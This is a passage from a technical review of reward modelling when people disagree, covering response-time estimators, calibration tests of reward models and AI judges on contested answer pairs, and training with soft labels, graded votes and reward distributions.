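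In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) derive an estimator that gives the correct average even if each judge is anonymous and votes only once. It multiplies each vote, again coded as 1 or −1, by a weight that is much larger for fast decisions than for slow ones, then averages the results. With b at 1, the weight is about 9 for a decision that takes 0.1 units of time, 3 at 0.25, 1 at 0.5, 0.16 at 1 and almost zero at 2. In the example above, the weighted average approaches −1 as votes accumulate, so this method can overturn a majority, which the theorem in *Time Will Tell* cannot do.

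Using response times requires stronger assumptions. Every judge has to follow the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary b, though they can have any preferences within broad limits. The developer doesn't need to know b, because the method estimates it from the fastest responses, which become rarer as b increases. Echenique and colleagues show that under these assumptions, a developer with enough data can find the answer with the highest average value, provided that values depend linearly on known features of the answers. Gölz and colleagues had proved that votes alone can't guarantee this.

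In simulations that met the assumptions, the estimator's error kept falling as the data grew, while the error of a Bradley-Terry model levelled off. The researchers also tested the estimator on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 after a delay of one day to a year. To get a target, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the results. They tried to recover the target's direction, meaning the trade-off between money and delay, from samples of anonymous choices.

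With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 for the new estimator and between 0.993 and 0.994 for a single Bradley-Terry model. The angular error fell from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The improvement is real, and the comparison doesn't favour the new method by design, since the target comes from choices alone. But the existing method was already close, and the choices involved two numbers that a participant can read at a glance, unlike two long answers.

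### Training reward models with response times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that makes weaker assumptions and works with one vote per pair. It uses only the order of the response times, and only among comparisons where those times reflect preference strength in roughly the same way.

1. Put comparisons into groups, for example by annotator, so that slow and fast readers are never compared with each other.
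2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the fastest vote to the slowest, and add a dummy comparison with a margin of zero at the end.
3. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely. The probability that a comparison comes first is e^m divided by the sum of e^m over the whole group, where m is the margin in favour of the chosen answer. The same rule then picks the next one from those that remain.

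Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the model gives the chosen answers margins of 1.5 and 0.5. The ranking has a probability of 39% if the vote with the larger margin was faster, and 19% if it was slower. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. When a group contains a single comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on votes and response times from simulated annotators who worked at different speeds, with 50 training comparisons per run. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. The table gives each method's accuracy on new comparisons after training on all the data.

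| How the votes and times arose | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random errors in votes and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The gain was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which is the most realistic of the three. Without grouping, using the response times was worse than ignoring them. Differences in speed between people are therefore a serious problem, but a developer can reduce it by recording who cast each vote. However, the main attraction of Echenique and colleagues' estimator is that it doesn't need this information. They assume a shared boundary, which rules out differences in caution, although they discuss ways to relax this assumption.

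The method then failed with real response times. MultiPref records how long each annotation took, so Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on it, grouping comparisons by annotator and text length. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, the models trained with times scored 47.2%, against 52.6% for Bradley-Terry. Models trained with a random ranking did about as well, at 47.7%. The method did work when the researchers ranked comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed, scoring 55.6%.

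One reason is that the times mostly measured other things. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. At four words a second, reading the two necklace answers, 409 words in all, would take over a minute and a half, whereas the gap in the tilted-bar experiment changed the average time by only 0.8 seconds. Grouping by length to correct for this weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05, because longer texts also tended to produce less agreement. The recorded time also included the work of rating several qualities and justifying choices, which the MultiPref annotators had to do.

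Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times may work better with a simpler procedure, in which annotators only choose between two answers. They also list influences on response times that this would not remove, including fatigue, boredom and pay. People can also take longer to choose between conflicting options that they value highly, so a slow vote may come from someone who cares a great deal.

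Most developers can't try any of this on the data they have. According to Echenique and colleagues, standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, though MultiPref does. They and Xing both recommend recording these times, since it costs almost nothing. But MultiPref gives only a single total per annotation, which combines reading, deciding and filling in forms. To isolate the decision, a platform would need to log at least when the annotator finished reading and when they chose. Even that may not fully isolate it, because people often make up their minds while they are still reading.

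## Tests of existing reward models and AI judges on contested pairs

Nearly all existing reward models were trained on votes without response times. If people split 6 to 4 on a pair, a model that fits the votes perfectly would give a 60% probability that a person prefers the majority's choice. Researchers have tested whether reward models come close to this, but the most common tests can't show whether they do.

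### Why the usual tests miss the problem

The standard test is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer the majority preferred. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so on the necklace pair, a model that gives the long answer a 60% chance and a model that gives it 99% are equally correct. Accuracy can look good even when people disagree a great deal. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, but the language model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. The model only picked winners, so the 72% figure doesn't show whether it was less confident on close pairs.

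Calibration tests assess the predicted probabilities themselves. They have been used in this field since at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published calibration plots for preference models. But a plot that pools all pairs can hide errors in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

| Pairs | Share of votes for the favoured answer | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 contested pairs | 55% | 75% |
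| 100 agreed pairs | 95% | 75% |
| All 200 | 75% | 75% |

The expected calibration error is zero, even though the model is severely overconfident on contested pairs and severely underconfident on pairs where judges agree. A better test takes three steps.

1. Collect several votes on each pair.
2. Use some of these votes to sort the pairs by level of agreement.
3. Within each group, compare the predicted probabilities with the remaining votes.

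Using the same votes for steps 2 and 3 would make even a perfect model look inaccurate. Suppose the population splits 80 to 20 on every pair, and the reward model always predicts 80% for the more popular answer. That answer gets over 99% of the votes among pairs where a panel of four is unanimous, so the model seems underconfident. It gets 50% among pairs where the panel ties, so the model seems overconfident. New votes on either group of pairs would split 80 to 20, as the model predicted.

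Few datasets allow such a test. Fang and colleagues assembled four public datasets with several annotations per comparison and about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tests AI judges against ten labels per pair, but the labels come from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash because human ones were too scarce. The test therefore measures how well a judge reproduces another model's variation, which may differ from human disagreement.

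### Predicted probabilities by level of agreement

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had analysed. They trained one set of models on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's vote. They grouped the test pairs by how much the annotators agreed, then averaged the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher.

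| Test pairs | MultiPref: pairs | Majority labels | All votes | HelpSteer2: pairs | Majority labels | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference (nobody preferred the other answer) | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% | 298 | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie (most annotators called it a tie) | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% | 117 | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% | 147 | 72.2% | 67.8% |
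| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% | 69 | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All | 500 | 76.2% | 64.7% | 576 | 72.5% | 68.8% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed. Training on all votes lowered the probabilities but did not separate the two groups of pairs.

The bottom row shows how pooling hides this. The MultiPref model trained on all votes gave its favoured answer an average probability of 64.7%, and its accuracy against individual annotators' labels was 64.8%. The match is approximate because it depends on how one counts ties, but by this measure the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. The model trained on majority labels was overconfident, with an average prediction of 76.2% and an accuracy of 66.3%.

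Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs using the same votes that they used to define disagreement, so one shouldn't expect a perfect model to predict 50% on diverging pairs. Many of these pairs come from populations that mostly agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the population is evenly divided on 200 and divided 80 to 20 on the rest. A perfect model would average 78% on pairs where four judges are unanimous and 72% on pairs where at least one dissents. The MultiPref models fall short of this 6-point gap. Their gap is 0.6 points with all votes and has the wrong sign with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the gap is 4 points with all votes, which might be close to that of a good model.

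HelpSteer2 can also be used to train reward models that predict each answer's rating from 1 to 5 directly. When trained on all ratings, these models rated the two answers 0.68 points apart on agreed preferences, 0.34 on agreed ties and 0.57 on diverging pairs. On pairs with significant preferences on both sides, the difference was 0.69, about the same as on agreed preferences. Training on aggregated ratings increased the differences to 0.81, 0.41, 0.71 and 0.83 respectively, but didn't change their order.

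These averages don't show that the models consistently lean towards one kind of answer. They are always calculated for the answer the model favours, so they can't fall below 50%, and random errors push them up. If a model's margins on evenly split pairs were 0.68 too high half the time and 0.68 too low the other half, its average would be 66%. Such errors would cancel over many pairs, but a policy trained on any one of these prompts would still learn to favour one answer.

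### Can a small margin identify a contested pair?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small margins identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They measured this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. A value of 1 means the margin separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

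| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Gemma 2, 27B) | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Rating regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
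| Rating regression, all votes | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Every model did slightly worse than chance, including two large public models that Zhang and colleagues had not trained. For Nemotron, a large margin was a better sign of disagreement than a small one.

Part of this failure comes from the output format, since the correct margin is zero both for a unanimous tie and for evenly opposed strong preferences. If all diverging pairs were evenly split, a scalar model that predicted every population's vote share exactly would separate them perfectly from MultiPref's 127 agreed preferences, but would do no better than chance at separating them from its 141 agreed ties. Its area under the curve against both groups combined would be (127 + 141/2) / 268, or 0.74. On HelpSteer2, which has fewer ties, it would be 0.86. Small panels lower these ceilings further, because some diverging pairs aren't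 really contested. Even so, the format probably doesn't account for the whole drop to between 0.40 and 0.49.

A plausible explanation for the rest is that margins partly reflect how different the two answers look. Tied answers are probably often similar, which would explain their smaller margins. Diverging pairs often differ in length or format, and a reward model that has learned to reward either will produce a large margin. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a distribution of values did better than chance, as the next section describes.

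### A test with 25 votes per pair

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reduced the small-panel problem by collecting 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. The prompts were open-ended, with no single correct answer. For each of six reward models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the difference in a pair's two scores and people's preferences, both on all pairs and on the most contested ones.

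One reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 on all pairs to 0.17 on the most contested 65%, and another's fell from 0.25 to 0.11. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are less well calibrated where people disagree, and suggest the reason is that the models train mostly on examples with higher agreement.

But most of this drop would happen even if the reward models worked equally well on all pairs. Removing the pairs with clear winners reduces the variation in human preferences, which lowers the correlation. If preferences are roughly normally distributed, dropping the clearest 35% of pairs halves the spread of preferences, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.22. With 325 pairs left, the standard error is about 0.05, so the observed 0.17 is consistent with no special weakness on contested pairs. The second model's expected correlation is 0.13, which is also close to its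 observed value.

Correlation also can't measure overconfidence, because doubling every margin leaves the correlation unchanged. The study's measure of disagreement treats an even split among judges and a unanimous tie as equally contested, and a single margin can't distinguish them either.

The results on all 500 pairs may be more informative. The six reward models' scores correlated with human preferences at between 0.05 and 0.40, and GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.24. Jiang and colleagues also used ordinary language models to score answers by how predictable their text was, and these scores did better than five of the six reward models. Existing reward models therefore seem to be poor guides to preferences on open-ended prompts generally.

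### AI judges

Developers increasingly replace reward models with AI judges, which are language models that read two answers and either name the better one or declare a tie. (A generative reward model works similarly, writing a judgment that serves as a reward.) On a contested pair, a judge can simply declare a tie to avoid picking a side. Zhang and colleagues used a standard prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark to measure how often a judge named a winner instead.

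| Test pairs | MultiPref: winner named | HelpSteer2: winner named |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, disagreement made no difference to how often the judge named a winner. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner somewhat less often on diverging pairs, but there were so few pairs that the difference could be due to chance.

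If 60% of people prefer the long necklace answer, a judge can reasonably name it the better one. But developers who count wins across a benchmark can overstate how much people prefer a chatbot. One that 60% of people prefer on every prompt could win 100% of the comparisons.

The judge's consistent leanings make this worse. On diverging pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over a flat statement that the model could not comply. On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, it gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked the user to clarify. Some of these choices may match a human majority, since diverging pairs include 3 to 1 votes.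 But a developer who deliberately chose a different policy will see lower scores on prompts where many people would support it.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in the use of ties. GPT-4.1 judged about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena, a website where people compare chatbots that can search the web. People declared a tie in 32% of the comparisons, including 11% where they found both answers bad, while GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4%. The gap is partly due to the instructions, which told GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. That is a much narrower idea of a tie than most people have.

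Each Search Arena comparison has only one vote, so these results don't show what GPT-4.1 did when people were divided. A single vote also makes it hard to tell whether a judge is wrong or the voter held a minority view. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three AI judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges might share a bias, but the overlap could also arise if they all correctly picked the more popular answer and the voter preferred the other one. Comparing whole systems averages out the noise in single votes, and in that comparison the judges shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 pairs of systems. This suggests that voter noise explains much of the overlap.

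*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine AI judges with 100 human annotators, mostly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On 51 items, all nine judges were wrong, meaning they didn't choose the most common human label. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the judges' answer on these items. Agreement among several AI judges is therefore poor evidence that people agree, though the researchers selected these items because the judges had been wrong.

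*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) also provides evidence that language models can recognize disagreement. Models and three human annotators answered questions about court opinions and dissents. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split 2 to 1 than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. However, a three-way split requires one annotator to choose "hard to say", so the models may partly be matching that answer instead of detecting disagreement. Although legal texts differ from chatbot answers, the result suggests that models with an explicit way to express doubt need not be as overconfident as those in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

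### Equally correct answers

Most reward-model benchmarks contain no contested pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses mostly answers that are objectively right or wrong, to avoid prescribing subjective preferences. The closest thing to a test on contested pairs is its Ties subset of 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model shouldn't strongly prefer "red" to "green".

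The Ties score combines two criteria. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. In mid-2025, the leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

The second criterion is relative, so a high score doesn't mean a model treats correct answers as equal. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 3 and every wrong answer 0. It meets both criteria, because the 3-point gap between "green" and the wrong answers is larger than the 2-point gap between "red" and "green". But a 2-point gap predicts that 88% of people will prefer "red" to "green".

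Ties also tests only one cause of an even split, because its answers are equally correct by design. A Skywork reward model based on Gemma 2 27B scored about 82 on Ties, but Zhang and colleagues found that a Skywork model of the same type detected diverging preferences no better than chance. QRM, also built on Gemma 2 27B, scored 83 on Ties but correlated at only 0.05 with human preferences on Jiang and colleagues' open-ended pairs.

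Researchers who reuse the benchmark often leave this subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both exclude it because it doesn't fit their evaluation method. In the second paper, a judge rates four answers from 1 to 10 and fails if the correct one ties for the top score. This rule makes sense when only one answer is correct, but a developer who uses it to choose judges is selecting for decisiveness.

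### Testing error bars

The error bars that *RewardUQ* tests measure a model's own ignorance, not disagreement among judges. The framework compares four methods of estimating them:

- training several small scoring networks on top of one fixed language model and measuring how much their scores differ;
- doing the same with several sets of small adjustments to the language model itself;
- running one model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off;
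- calculating how precisely the training data determine the weights of a final scoring layer.

The main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the error bars of the two scores don't overlap. The last method did best in most settings, though not all, but the language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a language model that already had reward-model training especially helped the first and last methods, since they don't adjust the language model themselves.

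All four methods gave reasonably calibrated predictions, with expected calibration errors below 0.1. The error for the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01, but this measure penalizes bounds only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would get a perfect score.

These results come from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which labels one answer in each pair as better and records no vote shares. Applying the same metric to contested pairs could be misleading. Suppose a reward model has learned from a million votes that the long necklace answer leads by 0.405. The error bars on the two scores are tiny and don't overlap, so the prediction counts as confident. If one randomly chosen person supplies the test label, the prediction will count as confidently wrong 40% of the time, even though the model's estimate of the vote share is exactly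 right.

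## Training experiments: soft labels, reward distributions and ensembles

Researchers have tried to make reward models handle contested pairs better by changing their training. The simplest approach keeps an ordinary scalar model and trains it on better labels. Other approaches make the model output a distribution for each answer, or replace it with several models.

### What majority voting does to the margin

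Suppose that 60% of the population prefers the long necklace answer, and that a developer asks three people and records only the majority's choice. The long answer wins if all three choose it or exactly two do, which happens with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

With five people, it wins with three, four or five votes:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

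A reward model trained on many pairs like this one has the lowest loss when it predicts these inflated shares.

| Population share | Correct margin | Share and margin, majority of three | Share and margin, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 64.8%, 0.61 | 68.3%, 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 84.4%, 1.69 | 89.6%, 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 97.2%, 3.55 | 99.1%, 4.75 |

Majority voting with three voters stretches these margins by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, and with five voters by 1.9 to 2.2. Because the stretch is nearly uniform, a developer could undo most of it by dividing every margin by a constant. A nearly uniform stretch would also leave contested pairs with smaller margins than agreed ones, so majority voting can't be the main reason reward models are equally confident on both.

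Recording one randomly chosen vote per pair avoids the problem, as noted earlier. To see why, let z be 1 if the judge chose the long answer and 0 otherwise. The loss for that vote is

−z ln σ(m) − (1 − z) ln σ(−m).

This loss is linear in z, so its average over many votes depends only on the average of z, which is 0.6. The expected loss and the best margin are therefore the same as with a soft label of 60%. Extra votes on the pair only reduce noise. The variance around the true share is 0.24 for a single vote and 0.024 for the average of ten votes.

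A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more pairs and more votes per pair. *Judging with Confidence* trains some AI judges on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and others on 50,000 prompts with one label each. In principle, a reward model should learn at least as much when the votes are spread over more pairs, since ten votes on one pair add nothing about the other pairs. But a developer still needs repeated votes on some pairs for testing.

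Fang and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels by training 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and testing them on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the majority-trained model's probabilities were worse than a constant guess. It still ranked 57.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.3% for the soft-label model. The benefit of soft labels was smaller or absent on some other datasets. On RewardBench, where most answers are clearly better or worse, soft labels sometimes reduced accuracy.

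Their soft labels are also flawed, because they discarded every pair with a tied vote. If 60% of the population prefers an answer, dropping the panels of four that split 2 to 2 raises its average vote share to 65.3%, which is slightly more inflation than a majority vote of three produces.

### Graded labels

Annotators often rate how much better one answer is than another, but developers often discard these ratings. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's Llama team collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues instead convert each level to a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it as z in the loss above.

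This gives the right target if the average label equals the population's vote share. Liu and colleagues compare this assumption to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox's actual weight.

Under this assumption, finer labels contain less noise. Suppose the true share is 80%. A yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can declare ties, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06. Tossing a suitably weighted coin can turn any finer label into a yes-or-no label, which adds noise and no information. Liu and colleagues use this fact to prove that finer labels reduce a model's tendency to fit noise.

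They tested this with simulated labels. A large Skywork reward model supplied the "true" vote shares, from which they generated coarser labels. They then trained two small models and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact simulated share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

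Allowing ties produced most of the gain. But the labels made little difference on new pairs from the training dataset, where the Llama model's log loss against the simulated shares fell only from 0.574 to 0.571.

A second experiment varied the proportion of ties but kept the number of training pairs fixed. Without ties, the Gemma model's log loss was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%. Ties apparently stopped the margins from growing too large. A model trained only on ties learned nothing useful, since giving every answer the same score fits them perfectly.

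The simulation made the average label correct by construction, so it can't show whether real annotators behave this way. Suppose that 60% of people find answer A slightly better and 40% find answer B much better. If these judgments are labelled 0.75 and 0, the average is 0.45, so the reward model learns to favour B even though most people prefer A. This is an error under the paper's assumption, but a developer might want it. Unlike ordinary votes, graded votes contain some information about how much people care.

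Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This would bring the labels closer to vote shares, but it would also require annotators to predict other people's opinions.

### Margin terms and label smoothing

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, wanted to estimate disagreement without paying for more human votes. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and converted the result into a number d between 0 and 1. A 5 to 5 split gives d = 0, a 6 to 4 split gives 0.2, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The training loss is then

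−ln σ(margin in favour of the chosen answer − d).

With a larger d, the margin must be larger to reach the same loss. When d is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the method only raises the margins on agreed pairs and never penalizes confidence on contested pairs more than usual. If the human labels are single random votes and the synthetic judgments split as the population does, the best prediction is 61% for a pair that splits 60/40 and 95% for one that splits 90/10. These predictions are somewhat overconfident, but they separate contested pairs from agreed ones more widely.

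For the test, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the average error fell from 26 percentage points to 23. Results barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. The improvement is small for a test of this size. The ten judgments also measure how much one language model varies, which may have little to do with how people differ.

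Label smoothing is an older technique that treats disagreement as error. It replaces every label of 1 with, say, 0.9, as if each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. The best prediction for a pair with a vote share of p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, so a 60% share becomes 58% and a 99% share becomes 89%. Smoothing therefore changes predictions most for pairs where people agree. It limits the size of every margin but adds no information about which pairs are contested. Halpern and colleagues distinguish it from soft labels for this reason.

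Smoothing can still partly correct the distortion from majority voting. It lowers the inflated shares from three-voter majority labels from 64.8% to 61.8% and from 97.2% to 87.8%, close to the true shares of 60% and 90%. This works only because majority voting and smoothing happen to distort the shares by similar amounts. With a hundred voters per pair, smoothing would leave most 60% pairs with a predicted share of nearly 90%.

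### Learning a distribution from ordinary votes

Better labels don't help a scalar model distinguish answers that are close in value from answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues address this with distributional preference learning, which has two versions. One is the Gaussian model described earlier, which gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation. Its loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the observed vote.

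The other version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced values and outputs a probability for each. To predict a vote, it adds the probability that the first answer has the higher value to half the probability that the two values are equal. Unlike a normal distribution, this version can represent an answer that half of people love and half hate.

Neither version needs more than one vote per pair. If judges consistently prefer one kind of answer in some comparisons and reject it in similar ones, the model can fit the votes better by giving that kind of answer a wide reward distribution. In the earlier artificial example, where answers above 0.8 were worth either a lot or nothing, the method correctly gave those answers wide distributions.

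Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained models on data that did not show which instruction applied. To measure the effect of this missing information, they calculated the variance between the answers' mean values as a share of the total, which also included the average variance within answers. A share of 1 would mean that all the variation was between answers.

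| Training data | Mean-and-variance model | Fixed-values model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness votes | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The measure fell when the two kinds of votes were combined, as it should if the model detects the conflict. The two columns differ widely, so the result depends heavily on the type of model. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same constant doesn't change this ratio, but it does depend on how far apart the model's scores are for answers to different prompts, which votes don't determine.

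### Using graded votes to set the scale

Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on graded votes. They assumed that a judge's valuations of the two answers differ by a random amount, and that the size of the difference determines the label. A difference below 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The model predicts the probability of each label, and training brings these predictions closer to the judges' actual labels.

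The fixed cut-offs provide a unit for measuring differences, which ordinary votes lack. For example, two populations can both split their votes evenly, with an average difference of zero, while the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5 in one and 3 in the other.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Ties | Slight preferences | Significant preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
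| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A Bradley-Terry model would learn a margin of zero from both populations, but the graded model can distinguish them if annotators mean roughly the same thing by "significantly better".

During training, Zhang and colleagues also allowed the two valuations to be correlated, and assumed a higher correlation when more annotators declared a tie. This partly addresses Thurstone's problem that the values of similar answers move together.

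To find contested pairs, they looked for a small difference between the means and large standard deviations. The table compares this method with two alternatives on the previous section's detection measure, for which 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
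| Mean and variance, ungraded votes | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ungraded model, which uses the loss from distributional preference learning, was much less accurate than the others. Using graded votes restored the accuracy and improved detection of contested pairs. The best detector was the model that predicts ratings and classifies an answer as divisive when it predicts many 1s and many 5s.

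A detection score of 0.615 is still low. If 40% of pairs are contested and the model's detection scores are roughly normally distributed, a developer who flags the 20% of pairs that look most contested would find that about 54% of them are. The comparison also somewhat favours the mean-and-variance models, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the weight of the standard deviations on 500 pairs with known disagreement, while the Bradley-Terry models used only their margins. Since a perfectly accurate scalar model could reach up to 0.74 on MultiPref, the result doesn't prove that detection at this level requires a distribution.

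The rating model did help Zhang and colleagues find useful examples in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They examined the 50 prompts with the most divisive answers. In 21 of them (42%), some chatbots complied and others refused, whereas this conflict accounted for only 4% to 5% of the disagreements they had labelled in the preference datasets. The benchmark's AI judge preferred compliance in all 21 cases.

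### When a predicted spread isn't disagreement

A model can output a distribution without learning anything about how people differ. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for several qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence. They tried two losses. One maximizes the probability of the observed ratings, which makes the standard deviation match the typical prediction error. The other draws a random value from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. On average, this second loss equals

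(mean − rating)² + sd²,

so it is always lowest when the standard deviation is zero.

Yet the second loss gave the better results. Starting from an existing Skywork reward model, it scored 92.9% on RewardBench, compared with 91.7% for the first loss and 92.0% for a version with no distribution. The order was the same with another starting model. The improvement probably didn't come from representing disagreement better. The training data came from HelpSteer2, and Zhang and colleagues note that its original public version excludes examples with high disagreement, so the model may have seen few of the pairs for which a spread would matter most.

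*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution of ratings. Its loss is the negative log probability that the chosen answer gets a strictly higher rating than the rejected one. In tests on the same 32-billion-parameter model, training with this loss gave accuracy 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher than training with the Bradley-Terry loss across several benchmarks.

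The paper argues that the distribution can capture disagreement among annotators because it can have more than one peak. But the loss also creates spread where there is no disagreement. Suppose everyone thinks two answers both deserve a 5. If the model gives both a 5 with certainty, neither can have a strictly higher rating, so the loss is infinite. To avoid this, the model has to spread out at least one of the distributions. A wide distribution might therefore mean that an answer divides people, or only that it often appears next to equally good ones. The training data contained one winner per pair, and the main experiments measured accuracy and calibration but didn't compare the distributions with split votes.

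Training with an extra label for answer quality reduced the reward model's expected calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. An AI model labelled answers as good, normal or bad, with some human correction. Training then steered the reward model's ratings towards 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones.

### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues use similar labels, called anchors, to solve the scale problem in mean-and-variance models. They set a low and a high quality threshold and label each answer by whether it exceeds neither, only the low one, or both.

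Two thresholds are enough because each answer has two unknowns. Let q₁ be the probability that an answer's value exceeds the low threshold t₁, and q₂ the probability that it exceeds the high threshold t₂. Write x₁ and x₂ for the corresponding points on the normal curve, so that Φ(x₁) = q₁ and Φ(x₂) = q₂. Then

1. mean − t₁ = sd × x₁, and mean − t₂ = sd × x₂.
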